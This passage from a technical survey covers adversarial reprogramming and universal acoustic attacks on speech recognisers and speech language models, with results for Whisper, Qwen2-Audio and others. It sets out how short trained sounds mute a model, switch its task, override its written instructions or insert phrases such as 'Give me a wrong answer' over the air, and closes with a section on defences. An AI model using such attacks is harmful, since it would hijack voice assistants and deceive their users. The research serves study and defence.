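| Lithuanian, 20 examples per command | 70.3 | 34.6 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Mandarin, speakers with dysarthria | 64.0 | 33.2 | 78.1 | 82.3 |

On Arabic commands, the program alone reached 94.8 per cent, close to the 98.6 per cent from fine-tuning. For Lithuanian, doubling the examples from 10 to 20 per command improved the program by only 0.2 points, while a network trained from scratch gained 6.6. Apparently, either no program could do much better with this network and mapping, or training could not find one that did. The best results, in the last column, required changing the network's weights, so they aren't reprogramming in the strict sense.

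For full speech recognition, Yang, Prabhavalkar and colleagues adapted an English recogniser with 270 million weights separately to each of seven other European languages. Before adaptation, its word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken) was 92.1 per cent. They found that one fixed noise pattern was not competitive, but they give no figure for it. Their main method inserts small trained modules at the input and between the frozen layers. With 11 million trained weights, it reduced the error rate to 11.9 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for fine-tuning the whole recogniser. They call this reprogramming, but the modules compute a different change for each recording and alter the network's internal signals, neither of which a fixed program can do.

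*Low-Resource Music Genre Classification with Cross-Modal Neural Model Reprogramming* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2022) extends reprogramming to music. It reuses pretrained networks to classify pieces by genre when training data are scarce, as an alternative to fine-tuning, which often takes a lot of memory and computation.

### Clip length and program length

No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise similar audio models on different clip lengths or sampling rates and then reprogrammed them. The audio results therefore show that reprogramming is feasible, but not that a larger input makes it easier.

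An appendix to *Voice2Series* contains the closest comparison. Yang, Tsai and Chen trained three types of network on four collections of sound. The last column shows the average accuracy over the thirty new tasks and the three network types.

| Training sounds | Clip length | Training clips | Classes | New-task accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 1 second | 105,000 | 35 | 87.7 |
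| Environmental sounds | 5 seconds | 2,000 | 50 | 84.0 |
| City scenes | 10 seconds | 13,900 | 10 | 82.1 |
| AudioSet (sounds from online videos) | 10 seconds | 2.08 million | 527 | 80.8 |

Accuracy fell as clips got longer, and Yang, Tsai and Chen suggest that the model trained on spoken commands may have done well because its clips were short. A short series does take up a smaller share of a longer clip, but the kind of sound, the number of training clips and the number of classes also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of d. The number of classes affects the label mapping. A seven-class task gets only one label per class from the model trained on ten city scenes, compared with five words per class from the speech model.

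Researchers have varied program length more directly in speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The network turns each recording into a list of 256 numbers, and similar lists indicate the same speaker. In *An Investigation of Reprogramming for Cross-Language Adaptation in Speaker Verification Systems*, Li, Chiu and Lee (2024) took three networks trained mostly on English and adapted them to Chinese speech. They placed half of the program before each recording and half after it, and also trained a layer at the output. The table shows the equal error rate in per cent, which is the error rate at the threshold where wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally common.

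| Program length (samples) | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.78 | 14.62 | 14.23 |
| 0 (output layer only) | 9.33 | 8.61 | 9.05 |
| 3,200 | 8.63 | 8.25 | 8.46 |
| 6,400 | 9.06 | 8.27 | 9.09 |
| 9,600 | 9.56 | 8.24 | 9.10 |
| 16,000 | – | 8.37 | 9.18 |
| 24,000 | – | 8.51 | 9.67 |

Most of the improvement came from the output layer. A short program helped a little more, but longer ones brought no real further gain, and for two of the networks they eventually did worse than no program. Performance held up with longer programs for WavLM, which has over 300 million weights, than for ECAPA-TDNN, which has 6 million. These networks accept recordings of any length, so lengthening the program also increased d without changing the weights, but this stopped helping beyond a certain point.

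Li, Chiu and Lee suspected that a long program makes different speakers seem more alike, because every recording then contains the same sound. During training, a 24,000-sample program made up 43 per cent of each padded two-second recording. To reduce the problem, they added different parts of the program to different copies of a recording, but this helped only slightly. They also suggested that longer programs may overfit, because the amount of training data stayed the same.

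The best length also depends on the training method. When a small parallel network was used to estimate gradients, WavLM's error rate fell from 8.89 per cent without a program to 7.83 per cent at 9,600 and 16,000 samples, then rose to 8.10 at 24,000. Li and Lee (2023), in *Efficient Black-Box Speaker Verification Model Adaptation with Reprogramming and Backend Learning*, had already found with this method that going from 3,200 to 8,000 samples lowered one network's error rate from 8.10 to 7.87 per cent but raised another's from 9.95 to 10.06.

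A short program can be enough when the required change is narrow. In *Hot-Fixing Wake Word Recognition for End-to-End ASR via Neural Model Reprogramming*, Ku, Chen and colleagues used one on a speech recogniser that missed wake words such as "Alexa" 98.1 per cent of the time. They trained 40 spectrogram frames, or 3,200 values, on 120 synthetic recordings per wake word. Placing these frames before each recording cut the misses to 22.9 per cent, while fine-tuning the whole recogniser cut them to 0.1 per cent. They tried several lengths and found 40 frames best, but don't give results for the others. The benefit shrank when the wake word came later in the sentence, probably because the incoming speech gradually overrode the program's effect on the recogniser's internal state.

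More recent work on time series often starts from networks trained on time series instead of speech. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares four families of these networks by training simple classifiers on their outputs. For speech models, *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) trains a short sound that, when played before any recording, makes a speech language model ignore its written instructions and do a different task.

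## A short sound that switches a speech recogniser to translation

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, can transcribe speech in its original language or translate it into English. A marker in the text given to its decoder, the part that writes the output, selects the task. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, trained a short sound that overrides this marker. When they added the sound to the start of a recording, Whisper translated the speech even though the marker was set to transcribe.

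### Training the sound

Let s be the sound, x_j a training recording, and y_j the English text that Whisper itself produces for x_j in translation mode. Raina and Gales leave the weights alone and adjust s to maximise

the sum over j of log P(y_j | s followed by x_j, transcription mode).

This is the same calculation used to train an image program, except that the output is a sentence and needs no label mapping. It requires Whisper's weights, which are public, but doesn't require human translations. An l-infinity limit caps the largest absolute sample value in s.

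Whisper works on 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings with silence, so d is 480,000 if we count waveform samples. A sound placed before a short recording replaces some of that silence, so lengthening the sound increases the program size but leaves d unchanged.

### Three strengths and four languages

Raina and Gales tested only one version of Whisper, the medium model with 769 million weights. The table shows results for French recordings that they hadn't used in training. English output is the average probability that the output is in English, according to a language detector. BLEU measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

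| Setting | Length (seconds) | Samples | Share of 30 seconds (per cent) | Amplitude limit | English output (per cent) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, no sound | – | – | – | – | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Weak sound | 0.64 | 10,240 | 2.1 | 0.02 | 42.9 | 8.6 |
| Medium sound | 0.64 | 10,240 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 62.4 | 11.0 |
| Strong sound | 5.12 | 81,920 | 17.1 | 2.0 | 98.2 | 17.5 |
| Translation, no sound | – | – | – | – | 100 | 17.4 |

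Raising the amplitude limit tenfold at a fixed length added about 20 percentage points. The strong sound added another 36 points, but it was eight times as long and had a limit ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Sample values normally run from −1 to 1, so a limit of 2.0 is effectively no limit. The strong sound is also hard to miss, since it lasts about half as long as an average French test recording.

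The same method worked for three other languages, each with its own strong sound.

| Language | English output (per cent) | BLEU with the sound | BLEU in translation mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| German | 95.5 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| Russian | 95.4 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| Korean | 98.1 | 8.5 | 9.7 |

Except in French, the translations were worse than Whisper's usual ones. On COMET, another quality score, Korean fell from 34.9 to 18.4, a much larger loss than on BLEU. Part of the problem was invented text. With the sound, 167 Russian translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one in ordinary translation mode, so Whisper seems to have interpreted the sound partly as words.

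### Length on its own

Better evidence about length comes from an easier task, making the model write nothing. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained sounds that make Whisper's first output the marker that ends a transcript. Sounds lasting 0.64 seconds, with an amplitude limit of 0.02, silenced eight versions of Whisper on 97.8 to 99.7 per cent of English test recordings. The weak translation sound had the same length and limit but switched only about 43 per cent of French recordings to translation. Besides the difference in language, muting requires only one output token, while translation requires a whole sentence.

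When Raina and colleagues shortened the muting sounds, the success rate fell fastest for the larger models. For the multilingual models, it was close to zero when the sound lasted 0.16 seconds, or 2,560 samples. The few recordings that the full-length sound failed to mute were unusually long. For the medium model, they averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the rest.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* repeated the muting test on two larger models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, which combine a speech encoder with a language model. The sound's amplitude was not limited at any length. The table shows the percentage of recordings for which the model produced no text. Greedy search picks the most likely token at each step, while beam search keeps five candidate texts and, for Granite-Speech, favours long ones.

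| Length (seconds) | Samples | Share of 30 seconds (per cent) | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 10,240 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 | 25,600 | 5.3 | 95.5 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 | 51,200 | 10.7 | 100 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 | 102,400 | 21.3 | 100 | 100 | 81.1 |

This is the closest audio counterpart to the tests of frame size on images, and here too a larger program worked better. A longer sound never worked worse than a shorter one, perhaps because a muting sound, unlike a program for speaker verification, doesn't have to preserve the differences between voices.

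Extra length did more than allow extra energy. A 3.2-second sound with sample values limited to ±0.005 muted Qwen2-Audio on 97.2 per cent of recordings, although its l2 norm could be at most 1.1. The 0.64-second sound had no limit and failed, but its l2 norm could have reached 101 even with sample values between −1 and 1. One possible reason is that the short sound occupies fewer of the 750 vectors into which Qwen2-Audio condenses its input (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025, *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*). If these vectors cover 30 seconds evenly, the short sound occupies 16 and the longer one 80. In Fort's experiments on language models, control also grew with the number of vectors the attacker could change. But the faint 3.2-second sound was trained with smaller steps than the loud sounds, including the 0.64-second one, so the short sound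 may have failed partly because the search missed a solution.

### Selecting a function or creating one

Whisper had already learned to translate, so the sound only has to select one of two existing functions. An ImageNet classifier never learned to count squares, so its program had to produce that behaviour using layers trained for something else. Raina and Gales limit this kind of attack to tasks the model has learned, and they left out the smaller versions of Whisper because those translate poorly. Strictly speaking, the sound doesn't reprogram Whisper, because translation isn't a new task for it.

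The sound seems to switch Whisper from one mode to another, since for almost every recording the output was either entirely English or contained no English. A stronger sound switched more recordings without producing partial translations. For French, the translation quality ended up level with that of Whisper's own translation mode. A long enough sound can make the switch reliable, but these experiments give no sign that it gives Whisper any new ability.

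A 3.2-second sound appears to have switched Qwen2-Audio from translation to transcription. The model had a written instruction to translate English speech into French, and without the sound about 81 per cent of its output was French. With the sound, 96 per cent was English, and the word error rate against the correct transcript was 6.3 per cent, close to the 5.2 per cent that the model achieves when asked to transcribe.

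But the sound may only have made the model answer in English, since translating English speech into English just produces a transcript. When the instruction was to identify the speaker's gender and reply in French, the model was right 91.5 per cent of the time with the sound and 91.7 per cent without it, but with the sound it gave 95 per cent of its answers in English. A second sound, trained on human transcripts instead of the model's own, performed almost identically on the training task. On the gender task, however, it reduced accuracy to 55.6 per cent, and the model often transcribed the recording instead of answering.

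Some sounds fall between selecting an existing behaviour and creating a new one. One sound, meant to silence Qwen2-Audio only when the speaker was a woman, suppressed its output for 92 per cent of women's recordings and 15 per cent of men's. The model could already recognise a speaker's gender and end its output at once, but making it end its output based on gender is a new combination of these abilities.

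Such combinations can be harder to produce. With a lower amplitude limit of 0.02, the sound that turned French translations into English transcripts worked nearly as well as before, with a word error rate of 7.9 per cent. But a sound meant to mute English and spare Chinese silenced only 18 per cent of English recordings, down from 85 per cent. The success rate of the sound that silenced women fell only from 92 to 85 per cent.

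### From single recordings to reusable sounds

These sounds developed from attacks that needed a new perturbation for every recording. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tried to make DeepSpeech, an early neural recogniser, transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different phrases of their choice, and succeeded every time. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's, or about 2.8 per cent of the recording's peak amplitude. They compare this gap to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking.

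Longer recordings seemed easier to attack, though Carlini and Wagner couldn't establish this statistically. They suggest an explanation other than input dimension. A long recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that already resembles the target phrase. Silencing needed only a quiet perturbation, more than 45 decibels below the speech, while each additional character in the target phrase required the perturbation to be about 0.1 decibels louder.

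The linear account of adversarial examples also worked less well for speech than for images. A single step along the signs of the gradient could cause transcription errors but couldn't produce a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the nonlinear conversion of the waveform and the network's many recurrent steps.

None of their perturbations worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues made some that still worked after simulated room distortion. They also hid perturbations beneath louder parts of the speech, where people can't hear them.

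### Playback through air

More recent sounds do work when played aloud and recorded. Sadasivan and colleagues played a four-second sound from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. Given the recording, Qwen2-Audio produced the phrase "Hey Qwen" in all ten sampled outputs. A sound trained without simulated distortions never worked. The test was small, and the model's input contained only the sound, with no speech that might have weakened its effect.

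*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) trained a separate sound, about one second long and designed to precede live speech, for each of 13 recognisers, including six versions of Whisper. When fed directly into the models, the sounds inserted a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript for 97.6 per cent of recordings and mostly left the rest of the transcript intact. A second set of sounds replaced the entire transcript for 93.4 per cent of recordings.

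Liu and colleagues report replacing the transcript with a chosen phrase only for models whose decoder writes one token after another. In these models, the sound can make the decoder write the phrase and then stop, so the speech that follows is not transcribed. The other recognisers tested label each short stretch of audio separately, so an opening sound has little effect on later words. How much a program can influence the output therefore depends on how the model processes its input as well as on the program's size.

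When the sounds were played through the air to three recognisers, insertion succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time on average and replacement 89.5 per cent. Indoors, the loudspeaker was only 10 to 20 centimetres from the recording laptop. In a moving car, insertion worked 77 to 83 per cent of the time. The inserted words can also affect whatever uses the transcript. After a sound added "Give me a wrong answer", a voice assistant said that the capital of the United States was Albuquerque.

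Liu and colleagues note that the earlier Whisper sounds were tested only digitally. Their own sounds change the text but don't switch the task. No one has tested whether a sound that switches Whisper to translation would still work when played aloud.

### Defences

Processing the audio before it reaches the model can stop an attack that wasn't designed to withstand that processing. When Sadasivan and colleagues passed their recorded sound through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, the attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero at every compression level. Changing the sampling rate by 20 per cent had the same effect. Noise reduction worked only at its strongest setting.

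An attacker who expects the processing can train the sound to survive it. Carlini and Wagner made perturbations that survived MP3 compression, but these needed about 15 decibels more distortion. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) covers attacks of this kind. Liu and colleagues included steady background noise in training and found that it barely reduced the attack's success. They report that short clicks over the sound reduced success noticeably, but give no figures. According to *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), most existing defences for speech recognisers assume small changes to the waveform.

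Comparing several recognisers is another option, because Raina and colleagues found that muting sounds trained for one size of Whisper had no effect on the other sizes they tried. Sounds trained on several models at once worked on two of them, but not on all. Running a second recogniser takes more computation, however. Keeping part of a model secret may not help, because in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) steered Qwen2-Audio's answers with one reusable perturbation that they trained without access to its language model.
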